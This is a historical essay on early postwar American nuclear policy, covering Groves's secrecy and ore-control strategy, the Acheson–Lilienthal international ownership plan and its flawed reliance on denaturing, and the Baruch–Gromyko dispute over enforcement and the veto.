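Groves also thought a lack of money would hold rivals back. He told the committee that no country was rich enough to take on such a project without affecting its economy. McMahon replied that people had once said Hitler could not afford a war. Groves answered that what counted was economic power, meaning factories, raw materials and labour. He added that most of these countries said they could not even subsist without American money, so they might have to borrow from the United States to build the plants "with which to attack us". Zaidi and Dafoe give a calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that supports McMahon: Soviet national output in 1946 was roughly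 fourteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. A copy at the American price, spread over four years, would have taken about 2 per cent of that output a year. The comparison is rough, and money cannot buy experience, but the figures make poverty a weak reason to expect a twenty-year delay.

When McMahon pointed out that the project's scientists had other estimates, Groves said that some agreed with him and that their estimates depended on how closely they had dealt with the industrial problems. But on 1 June the Interim Committee had met the industrialists, who had worked mainly on those problems. According to Atomic Archive, the meeting further convinced the committee that the American lead in production facilities was three to ten years. The top of that range is half of Groves's usual figure.

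### The Combined Development Trust

Groves had another reason for confidence, which he kept from the public. Wellerstein writes that Groves saw control of ore, even more than secrecy, as the key to the monopoly. In 1944 the United States and Britain had set up the Combined Development Trust, which Groves chaired, to buy uranium and thorium around the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, the trust's purpose was to deny ore to the Soviet Union and other countries. To keep the spending secret from Congress, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

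On 3 December 1945, Groves sent the results of a world survey to Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as Secretary of War (Groves 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). "Trust countries" here means countries whose ore the Trust counted as under its control.

| Material | Trust countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing it | 97% | 3% |
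| Large, lower-grade uranium deposits that could be developed early | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade uranium deposits, ten years or more ahead, if cost did not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |
| Thorium supply | about 65% (India and Brazil) | about 35% |

The 97 per cent figure is a share of current output and does not measure how much ore lay in the ground. In the third row, the Trust countries are in the minority. Groves discounted that row because he thought the Soviet deposits would probably be unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". But a government that badly wanted a bomb might well disregard costs, as his own project had often done. Groves did warn Patterson that the figures were rough approximations and that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible.

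Groves presented the survey that month to the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body that supervised the Trust. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record him as saying there was no evidence of high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. This offered little reassurance, because the country admitted few foreign geologists. Franck's committee had reached the opposite view based on the country's size.

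According to the minutes, the Trust also wanted to extract the best ore as early as possible, and hoped to exhaust the Belgian Congo's deposits in ten years. In the Indian state of Travancore, where the British were negotiating over sands that contained thorium, mining had stopped and the Trust's governments had full control of exports. In Portugal the Trust was seeking complete control of the uranium deposits, which were large enough for another country to use in extensive experiments. Groves asked the committee to restate the general policy, which was to try to secure exclusive control of all deposits "wherever they might be situated". Patterson saw no alternative until the governments could reach some wider arrangement with adequate assurances from other powers. Byrnes agreed, and so did Bush, who had warned in 1944 against relying on a monopoly. Later that month Byrnes was in Moscow winning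 Soviet support for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The United States and Britain had reason to keep a fallback if they doubted the negotiations would succeed, but this one gave them a growing stake in the arrangement they were offering to replace.

At the Senate hearing, Senator Thomas Hart noticed that Groves had left raw materials out of his forecast and asked whether he had anything to say about them. "Not in an open hearing, sir," Groves answered, and he told the reporters behind him that his refusal did not mean he knew the answer. Four days later he sent Patterson the survey and asked in the letter that the figures be kept even from American citizens, who "might be tempted to profit by the information". Publicity could also have encouraged mine owners to raise their prices, and Groves had already noticed a worldwide trend towards nationalising uranium. Early in 1946 army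 censors removed references to thorium from the Franck Report. Wellerstein doubts that the underlying science was still secret and thinks the censors were probably hiding American interest in the metal.

### An enforceable agreement or "exclusive supremacy"

In January 1946 Groves gave Congress an analysis, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, in which he saw only two choices. There could be either a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy in the field" for the United States and its dependable allies. If atomic weapons were to exist, he wrote, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most".

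In his November testimony, Groves described what he would have counted as enforceable. Inspectors would have to be able to go anywhere without warning, including into private homes, because the theory behind the bomb had begun as work on blackboards. They would see every company's trade secrets. Each would remain loyal to his own country, and Groves said he would want a second man in every plant to watch the American inspector. If a government turned inspectors away, the United States would have to be ready to go to war at once, but he did not believe Americans would attack another nation because an official had been refused entry to a city with a supposed smallpox epidemic. He thought inspection would become hopeless once many countries had atomic power plants, because the same material could be used for peace or war.

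The scientists had to answer these objections even if the twenty-year forecast was wrong and the Soviet Union was only four years from a bomb. The objections also set a standard that hardly any agreement could meet, which left supremacy as the practical choice. Groves still endorsed the declaration that Truman had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, wanted rapid international action, and thought inspection could be a strong influence but never a guarantee. He put more hope in free travel between countries, which he believed would make it impossible for a dictator to rule a large nation.

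Groves told the senators that the United States could stay ahead of any other nation "for all time to come" if both sides kept the same rules about secrecy. But he conceded that being a few steps ahead would do no good if a rival was close behind and "they have enough". The Franck committee had made nearly the same argument against trying to win an arms race. Supremacy therefore required keeping rivals from getting any bombs, since building more than they had would not be enough, which is why the ore mattered so much to Groves.

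### How secrecy helped Groves win arguments

At a public meeting in Washington on 11 December 1945, Groves said that the bomb was a problem for his listeners' grandchildren. When someone objected that the project's scientists almost unanimously disagreed with him, he replied that they did not understand the problem.

Groves was hard to argue with because he controlled most of the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how secrecy rules inside the Manhattan Project had stifled Bush, Conant and Szilard in late 1944 and early 1945, when they disagreed with him about Soviet access to good ore. After the war, the public gave his predictions more weight than anyone else's because people assumed he had more secret information than others did. In early 1946 Truman believed the monopoly would last, a belief Zaidi and Dafoe trace directly to Groves's influence. Groves also questioned the discretion or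 loyalty of opponents, including Bohr and Szilard, and nearly displaced Lilienthal's board of consultants by recommending his own technical advisers for the job.

Secrecy also misled American war planners, who did not know the size of the arsenal. A war plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would have 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that Groves was denying them intelligence. Very few people in Washington knew how small the arsenal was when he told Congress that the country must have "the most".

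The scientists were bound by the same rules as Groves, so they could not publish figures to refute him. Some of them attacked the value of secrecy instead. The University of Chicago Magazine printed a reply to the demand "Let us keep the secret to ourselves". The writer questioned the assumption that secrecy means security, using the familiar argument that armour had followed the lance but there was no defence against the bomb. Groves also told the senators that he saw no hope of a defence. The reply was therefore a good answer to anyone who thought the secret would protect the country after a rival had the bomb, but it did not address Groves's claim that a rival would need twenty years to get one.

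### What the public wanted

Surveys in September 1945, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb with other countries, and about 90 per cent thought the United States could not keep it for long. These answers are reasonably compatible, since someone who expects to lose an advantage in five years may still want to keep it until then, though Zaidi and Dafoe see a tension between them. Most Americans agreed with the scientists, not Groves, that the monopoly would be short. But they had not accepted the scientists' conclusion that the country should give it up in exchange for an agreement.

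The wording of the question probably mattered too. In October only 17 per cent favoured international control through the United Nations Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. In a report on the opinion surveys of the 1940s, republished by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Eberhart (2020) found overwhelming opposition to giving the United Nations control of the bomb. Most of those asked took this to mean giving the secret to foreign countries, although the scientists had spent months telling people that there was no secret to give.

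### The spy scare and "restricted data"

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been collecting atomic information in Canada and the United States. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the Canadian atomic programme, admitted passing secrets to Soviet agents, and a British court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the confidential source for the first stories, though other historians suspect someone in the FBI or the Justice Department.

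The spy affair weakened both sides' arguments but helped only Groves's side politically. It suggested that there were secrets worth stealing, contrary to the scientists' slogan, and that the United States was failing to keep them. By Groves's own account of the bomb, spies should not have mattered much, since they could steal documents but not an industry's experience, and he later played down what they had achieved. Support grew for the May–Johnson Bill, which would have given the army a large part in running atomic energy at home, and Truman declined to back civilian control. Rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate the scientists at Oak Ridge, and some scientists became less willing to support international control.

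McMahon's Senate committee was then working on a rival bill for a civilian commission. In *Atomic Secrecy*, a 1979 article in *The Progressive*, Buell writes that early drafts took the free spread of scientific information as their basic principle, and that the spy stories shifted the emphasis to controlling it. By his account, the senators could not always tell where science ended and technology began, so they created a new category, "restricted data", to cover both. This drafting history is more useful than Buell's broader claim that the idea of an atomic secret was a myth that served the powerful. His magazine was fighting a government attempt to suppress an article on the hydrogen bomb at the time.

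The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, kept the civilian commission and the new category of restricted data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except what the US Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely release. The inclusion of power fits the advice in a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper from early 1946, later published by the State Department. The paper, drafted in consultation with Groves, recommended treating information essential to industrial atomic energy like the know-how of the bomb itself.

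Michael Falcone notes in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues that the American government had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised one. The Tolman committee had judged the project's work subject by subject, but the Act made everything in the category secret until the Commission released it. Congress left Truman's earlier distinction between science and know-how out of the definition and made no exception for facts that a scientist might work out without the government's help.

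## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership

In March 1946 five American consultants proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own uranium mines and run the plants that produced fissile material, and that countries should lose the legal right to do either. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) made this proposal in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* after giving up on a simpler plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

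### The board and Oppenheimer's part in it

Byrnes had set up a committee under Acheson in January to work out what safeguards would protect the United States in the coming United Nations talks. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a Wall Street lawyer. They decided at their first meeting that they could not judge safeguards without a plan to apply them to, and appointed a board of consultants under Lilienthal to write one. The board included Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Winne, a vice-president of General Electric.

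The board worked for more than seven weeks and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Its members recalled in the introduction to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that they had started with very different views and had expected only to list alternatives. They ended up unanimously supporting one plan, which they offered as "a place to begin". Byrnes published it for discussion and made clear that it was not government policy. Even Groves signed the committee's covering letter, in which its members called the report the most constructive analysis of international control they had seen.

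Oppenheimer was the only physicist on the board. *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity* (Borghi, 2019) credits him with the idea of the Authority and traces it back to the ideas about openness he had heard from Bohr at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer believed that permanent peace would require a world government, which he knew was out of reach. The Authority was a smaller step, a "partial renunciation" of sovereignty that covered only uranium mines, atomic plants and laboratories.

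Acheson wrote in his memoirs that everyone agreed Oppenheimer had the most stimulating and creative mind among them. Groves recalled, less warmly, that "everybody genuflected." Both were remembering a very famous man, and their accounts may understate what the others did. The report compares the Authority to a business corporation, its staff to the young people then joining the airlines, and its overseers to the congressional committees that examine budgets. Lilienthal and the three executives probably contributed more to those comparisons than Oppenheimer did.

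### Why inspectors alone would not be enough

After Hiroshima, many people's first thought was to outlaw the bomb. Like Franck's committee, the board began with inspection as the way to enforce a ban, and studied it with a technical committee of Manhattan Project experts. All five board members concluded that a ban enforced only by inspectors offered no prospect of security.

The board's main reason, given in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, was that peaceful and military work are identical for most of the way. A power station's reactor can also produce plutonium for a bomb. A country could sincerely renounce bombs and still own nearly everything it needed to make them, and its neighbours would have only its word and the inspectors to rely on. The resulting suspicion could wreck the agreement even if nobody had meant to cheat, because a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would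 have a strong motive to start its own secret work. The board thought no amount of technical skill could cope with this pressure.

Inspection posed serious practical difficulties. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable. Experts had estimated that one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably students were working. Companies would have to reveal some of their trade secrets. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and thought governments would inevitably obstruct or bribe inspectors, or be accused of doing so.

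The Acheson–Lilienthal report also argued that inspection was unlikely to attract good people. Looking for signs of bad faith all day would give inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and the work might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they inspected, and could not look for a process they had never heard of.

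Groves had raised several of these objections in November. The board accepted them but still thought inspection vital to any system of control, so it proposed giving the inspectors much less to do.

The board may have been too pessimistic about inspection. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, points out that today's rules allow countries to enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, which the board thought could not work. That such a system has run for decades counts against the board's unqualified conclusion. But the board was judging inspection as part of a plan to leave no country with bombs, whereas the largest nuclear powers have kept theirs and so have never had to rely on inspectors for their survival.

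### Why control could start with uranium

The plan depended on the fact that every route to a bomb began with uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into fissile material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The board wanted to control thorium as well, mainly to compensate for any uranium that escaped control. An American official had reportedly predicted that people would soon extract atomic energy from common materials such as clay. The board admitted that control would have been vastly more difficult if that had been right.

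The board also considered fusion, the joining of light nuclei that heats the sun, and thought people might never learn to reproduce it on earth. The United States tested a fusion device in 1952, but the conclusion about uranium still held because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off.

The geology was less certain. Nuclear Policy 101 explains the board's confidence by saying that people then thought uranium was extremely scarce. The board was more careful in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It described uranium and thorium as fairly abundant around the world and expected prospectors to find many new sources, but understood from geologists that high concentrations occurred only under very special conditions. The Authority would therefore have to survey only limited areas. This was reasonable as long as a country needed rich ore, but not if the Soviet Union was willing to pay to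 use the low-grade deposits in Groves's survey.

The board claimed only that its system would remain valid for a decade or two. In its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (December 1946), the UN Atomic Energy Commission accepted the premise that uranium and thorium were, "as far as we know", the only raw materials for nuclear fuel.

### Dangerous and safe activities

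The board did not want to give the Authority a complete international monopoly because it thought countries would find one so hard to live under that they might never accept it, or might later stop supporting it. The board therefore tried to distinguish work that could contribute to a bomb from work that could not.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of the right quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. This applied even if the other two problems remained unsolved, so a uranium mine was dangerous even in a country with no reactors. An activity was safe if it was physically incapable of contributing to a bomb, even with little supervision and whatever its operators intended.

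| Activity | Class | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Anyone |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Countries and private bodies, under licence |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Countries and private bodies, under licence and some supervision |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
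| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Dangerous | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The Authority only |

If dangerous activities belonged to the Authority alone, inspectors would not have to judge anyone's motives. A uranium mine run by anyone else would be a violation, which the board called a "red light", and so would an unauthorised plutonium reactor. If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to follow the ore and prove that somebody meant to misuse it. The board argued that it is far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to tell whether a lawful one is being run unlawfully. This is probably the best idea in the report, and it does not depend on anyone's good faith.

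Safe power stations, however, needed fuel that only dangerous plants could make. The board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the Authority would own roughly half of any large atomic power industry. The board also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". For example, it wrote that the Oak Ridge enrichment plants were very large and used an enormous amount of power, and that this would quite probably always be true but was not a law of nature. Engineers later developed gas centrifuges, which need far less space and electricity and are much easier to hide.

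### What the Authority would own, run and license

The Authority's first task would be to gain control of the world's uranium and thorium by owning or leasing the deposits. It would do all the mining, own the refineries and the stocks, and sell by-products such as radium through ordinary trade. Its geologists would survey the world continuously. The board hoped they could rule out areas one by one and so need less access over time, but wanted them to keep the right to return to any region as knowledge improved. Such access was a large concession to ask of a government as closed as the Soviet one.

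The Authority would also own and run all plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Plutonium reactors give off large amounts of heat, which the Authority would supply as steam or electricity for the host country to use as it liked.

The Authority would do research too, including on atomic explosives. The board argued that nobody yet knew what was possible in that field, and that the Authority could recognise a new danger only if it was the first to know about it. Research would also attract good scientists, whom a purely policing body could neither recruit nor keep.

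The Authority would license safe activities and lease out the nuclear material for them. A university that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval, and the Authority would lease denatured fuel to the university's government. Designs for power reactors would have to leave no room for inserting uranium or thorium, from which the operators could make new fissile material. The board suggested fixed structural parts of iron or lead. Countries might bid against each other for these power stations, with those short of coal and water power offering the most.

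Systematic inspection would be needed only for raw materials. The Authority's engineers would visit licensed reactors mainly to give advice, but would notice a good deal while there. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might "request" the country to admit the Authority's staff. This raised many questions, as the board admitted, and the most obvious is what would happen if the country refused.

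The board was not consistent about secret bomb programmes. In an early chapter it wrote that making bombs would take a vast effort, but that it was not claiming this effort would be impossible to conceal. Later it wrote that the effort would involve so many separate undertakings, each illegal and many hard to disguise, that it "should be impossible to hide". The later claim assumes that the Authority is already running, which partly explains the difference, but it is still a strong claim to make about a country where most foreigners could not travel freely.

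### If a country seized the plants on its soil

Any country that hosted the Authority's plants could take them over. The board therefore proposed spreading mines, plants and stocks so that no country had a strategic advantage. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report said that in 1946 all the plants were in the United States, and other countries could find security only in American good intentions or in secret programmes of their own. A country that feared the United States would feel safer with similar plants inside its own borders, even though the Authority ran them.

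Suppose the Authority has plants in countries A, B and C, and A sends troops into the plant on its territory. The token United Nations guard there cannot stop them. But B and C learn of the seizure immediately, and they do not have to argue about what A intends, since a peaceful country has no reason to seize the plant.

A still has no bombs. The Authority has kept its stocks small and denatured them where it could, so A has to produce or purify enough fissile material and then make it into weapons. The board estimated that A would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. In that time B and C can put pressure on A, attack it with conventional forces, or take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs too. Seizing the plant therefore warns the other countries and gives A a short lead at most, so a government that foresees this has little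 reason to do it.

This depends on B and C acting. Nuclear Policy 101 says that the plan relied heavily on countries' willingness to go to war. The board was vaguer, writing of "counter-actions" and "all possible measures of defense" without saying who had to do what, and Baruch later tried to fill the gap by adding punishments fixed in advance. The board's design partly answers Groves's objection that Americans would not go to war over an inspector turned away from a city, because troops in a plutonium plant are a much clearer provocation. But it could not ensure that anyone would respond.

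Small countries would have had less protection. The board wrote that none of "the major powers" need feel insecure, but a country with no plant of its own would have depended on those that had one. The year of warning could also shrink, because a government might quietly design a bomb and train people to build it before it seized anything. Drawings and calculations are much harder to find than a mine. Above all, the estimate assumed that denaturing would keep a country from putting the material it had seized straight into a bomb.

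### Denaturing and why it proved unsound

Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with other isotopes of the same element, so that it could still fuel a reactor but supposedly could not make a bomb. For uranium, this meant diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238. For plutonium, the main unwanted isotope is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. The neutrons it emits spontaneously can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes of either element.

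The board wrote that denatured material would be unusable for effective explosives "by any methods we now know" unless someone removed the denaturant, which would require large and complex plants. It called the prospect of a more ingenious bomb that could use such material "dubious", but conceded that developments that seemed possible in principle might change this. Most readers missed these qualifications. Time called the statement on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and noted that only a handful of insiders knew how denaturing would work. Time overstated its importance, since the rule that only the Authority could mine uranium did not depend on denaturing. But the public could hardly judge, because the technical facts were secret.

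Questions about denaturing soon led Groves to consult the State Department and then convene a group of Manhattan Project scientists. Twelve experts, among them Bethe, Compton, Glenn Seaborg and two members of the board, Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed a statement that the State Department (1946) released on 9 April. They wrote that denaturing alone could not make a system of control safe, and that the report had never claimed it could. They estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and purify enough material for a significant number of bombs. A country that already had such plants would need only some months. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would be unwise to count on even a year.

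The twelve added that in some cases denaturing "will not completely preclude making atomic weapons", though it would make them much less effective. This admission was more serious than the one about hidden plants, because it meant a country might make weapons from some denatured material without processing it first. They still expected denaturing to play "a helpful part".

Some of the scientists had reason to go further because, according to Nuclear Policy 101, they knew of improved bomb designs that might overcome early ignition. These included hollow cores, which scientists had proposed before the first test in July 1945 but considered too risky for the bombs used on Japan. American tests in the late 1940s showed that such improvements worked.

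The mistaken belief that plutonium from power stations was harmless lasted much longer, and secrecy helped keep it alive for thirty years. *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2019) describes how European governments in the 1970s defended selling plutonium extraction technology by arguing that bombs made from such material would be weak and unreliable. The public had no figures to dispute this until September 1976, when a research team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter found two declassified 1945 memos on the question.

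The American government has since abandoned the idea for plutonium. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) states that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used to make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient and efficient.

The successful American test of "reactor-grade" plutonium in 1962 is weaker evidence than it sounds, though people often cite it as proof. Jones (2013) explains in *US 1962 nuclear weapons test of reactor grade Plutonium* that the term then covered any plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240. Since the 1970s officials have called plutonium with between 7 and 19 per cent "fuel-grade", and the government has never revealed how much plutonium-240 the test device contained. The Department's general finding does not depend on that test.

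The idea of diluting uranium has proved sounder. Nobody can make a bomb from low-enriched uranium without enriching it further, so dilution is an effective barrier as long as there are no hidden enrichment plants.

If plutonium could not be denatured, power stations that ran on it would no longer have counted as safe. The Authority would have had to own many more of them, moving towards the complete monopoly that the board thought countries would not accept. A country that seized a store of plutonium might also have had bombs much sooner than the board expected. Nuclear Policy 101 puts the time for fitting weapons-usable material into a ready device at days or even hours. The ban on national mines and plants would still have given warning of secret programmes that started from ore.

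### What the board thought secrecy was worth

The board accepted the conclusion of the "no secret" argument, that no country could keep a monopoly, but not the slogan. It knew that this claim was "perhaps the most controversial" of the three reasons that Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers had given for international control. It acknowledged strong arguments that other countries lacked the necessary experience and industry. But it countered that the basic science had spread worldwide, that the industry needed was the same kind that countries were already building to raise living standards, and that other governments had an overwhelming incentive to try.

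On timing, the board wrote only that people generally admitted the situation would have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. Five years was the upper end of the Chicago scientists' public forecast, and twenty was Groves's figure. The board's plan did not depend on who was right, so it did not take a side.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report separated the American monopoly into knowledge and physical things, which Truman had failed to do at his news conference. The United States had bombs, plants, ore, and people with practical experience, and explaining some theory to a United Nations committee would not transfer any of these. The board thought theory could still help a rival avoid methods that would not work, settle some features of a design, and work on several steps at once. This might save "a year or so", or no significant time. The board could not give a reliable estimate because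 it did not know what any rival was planning or how much that rival already knew.

Acheson's committee gave a slightly more definite estimate in its covering letter. If a country already had the industry, scientists and ore to build bombs within five years, the first disclosures might shorten that "by as much as a year". The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could move that fast, and thought the information would make no appreciable difference to a slower programme. Groves signed this letter too. He and Oppenheimer disagreed about how long the monopoly would last, but each had now signed an estimate that the theoretical secrets would save another country about a year at most.

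The board acknowledged that any workable form of international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, since the United States would eventually have to hand over its knowledge and plants. It insisted that this was "only acceleration" of something bound to happen anyway. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have the plants on its soil and would be well placed to make bombs. Its advantage would depend on those plants, and less and less on keeping other people ignorant. Once the plan was fully working, there would be no secrets left about atomic energy.

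### Releasing information in stages

Acheson's committee described four points at which the United States would have to release information.

| Point in the process | What the United States would release | What it could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations discusses the plan | What delegates need to judge whether it would work | Most other secret science, know-how and bomb design |
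| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Know-how and bomb design |
| The Authority is ready to take over industrial production | Know-how for the plants | Bomb design |
| The Authority is ready to take over research on explosives | Bomb design | Nothing |

The board compared the first release with the categories Tolman's committee had drawn up for the army. Everything the delegates needed was already public, in the group the committee wanted to release at once, or in about a third of the group it wanted to release eventually. The committee had recommended those releases for American security, assuming there would be no international control. The first step would therefore give away little that the government's experts wanted to keep for good. This is a good answer to anyone who saw the talks as a giveaway, but it does not cover the later stages, when the know-how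 and finally the bomb design would also be released.

The board also argued that withholding too much information would be self-defeating. Byrnes had said that nothing obliged the United States to give information to the UN commission. The board replied that the commission could not begin its work without information, and that delegates had to know enough to see that nobody was hiding anything important. Later, the Authority itself might never start working if it was given too little information. When the Authority took over raw materials, every country would have to tell it everything they knew about ore. For the United States, that would presumably have included Groves's secret survey.

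The plan fixed only part of this order. The Authority had to begin by getting control of raw materials, because nothing else would be reliable until it had done so, and it had to have the relevant information before it took on each new task. Governments could negotiate almost everything else, including how long each stage would last and when the United States would hand over its ore, its stocks of fissile material, Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. Acheson's committee wrote that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when it proposed the plan or even when the Authority opened. The committee left the timing to the American government.

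The board left the timing open because it reasoned that timing might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. This was correct as engineering, and the board had no authority to settle American policy on the country's stock of bombs. But the timing was likely to matter more to the Soviet government than anything else in the report. The Authority would need access to Soviet ore near the beginning, while the report gave no date for the Americans to stop making bombs.

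## The Baruch and Gromyko plans

Baruch and Gromyko disagreed most sharply about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its bombs, which meant that the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to foreigners while the United States was still armed. Gromyko wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before countries settled how control would work, so the United States would have to give up its weapons in return for promises that nobody could yet check.

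### What Baruch kept and what he changed

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. The Atomic Development Authority would still control dangerous work, license everything else and spread its plants around the world. Baruch relied less on denaturing, and told the delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated it.

Baruch loosened the rules on mining. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had wanted the Authority to own or lease the deposits and do all the mining itself. Baruch said only that the Authority should bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", in whatever way suited the geology and economics of each deposit, and should interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Private companies could therefore have gone on mining under the Authority's control. This was easier for mine owners to accept, but it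 meant finding a private mine would no longer prove a violation.

Baruch made complete information on the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's "earliest purposes". He argued that nobody could plan fair production and distribution until everyone knew where the ore was. This early survey was less of a change than critics suggested, since the board had also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials. The United States and Britain had already surveyed much of the world in secret. The proposal would have required the Soviet government to let foreigners map its deposits.

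The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's plants or those it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running dangerous projects without its licence

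He also suggested that courts might punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

Baruch's reason was that other countries would have very little time to respond. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The board had used a similar estimate to reassure people that other countries would have time to respond, but Baruch used it to argue that they would not have time for a long debate first.

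The United Nations Charter allowed any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to veto punishment, including its own. Baruch therefore said there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, but stressed that he was not proposing to change the veto on anything else.

This was a serious attempt to fill the gap the board had left on enforcement. With the veto in place, the penalties would have bound small countries and exempted the five powers, including the two most likely to have large atomic industries. Baruch could also point to earlier weapons bans that had failed because nothing enforced them. Six days after the speech, Truman told reporters he endorsed "all the provisions which are in it", according to the Truman Library.

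Baruch went further than the plan's formal terms when he said that before a country gave up its "winning weapons" it needed a guarantee of safety against germ warfare, gas and perhaps war itself. He did not make this a condition for ending bomb production, but a suspicious listener could have concluded that the Americans would keep their bombs until war had been abolished.

### Whether the veto mattered

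The columnist Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson both thought the veto was beside the point. Acheson explained why in a long conversation on 2 November 1946, which Ross recorded for the American delegation in *Memorandum of Conversation*. He said that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce the law against a great power, and that everyone in the United States had the Soviet Union in mind as the possible violator. If it broke the treaty, most countries would side with either Moscow or Washington and war would follow, whatever the treaty said about punishment. The same would happen without a treaty. He called the talk of enforcement "really paper talk" and said that Baruch had led the United States into "an insoluble problem".

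Acheson was right that abolishing the veto would not have created a force able to defeat the Soviet Union, but the veto still had some legal importance. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence after an armed attack, and a country that took over a plant on its own soil would not have attacked anyone. On a strict reading, other countries could not lawfully have used force against it without the Council's approval, which a permanent member could block. A treaty could have addressed this by providing that a grave violation might justify self-defence. According to Ross's memorandum, Baruch's staff were considering something similar by November, and Acheson said that one of them, Herbert Swope, was "sick of" the argument about sanctions and the veto.

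Some American officials had wanted from the start to avoid discussing enforcement. James E. Doyle, a State Department official, advised Acheson less than two weeks after Baruch's speech that it was unwise to take up the issue yet (Doyle, 1946, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*). He wanted the talks to explore first what an international authority would have to do. This was probably the better order, since the delegates made progress that autumn when they discussed mines and plants but never settled the question of punishment.

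### Gromyko's case for a ban first

The Soviet draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), would have required countries never to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and to destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would have punished violators inside its own borders. Gromyko defended this as a matter of sovereignty in the speech reported in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

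Gromyko started from the General Assembly's instructions to the commission, which were to ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. He asked why anyone should go on stockpiling bombs if everyone agreed on that. He thought that a ban would improve relations between countries and that the commission could work out some of the details later. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, he also mentioned poison gas, which governments had already banned in war.

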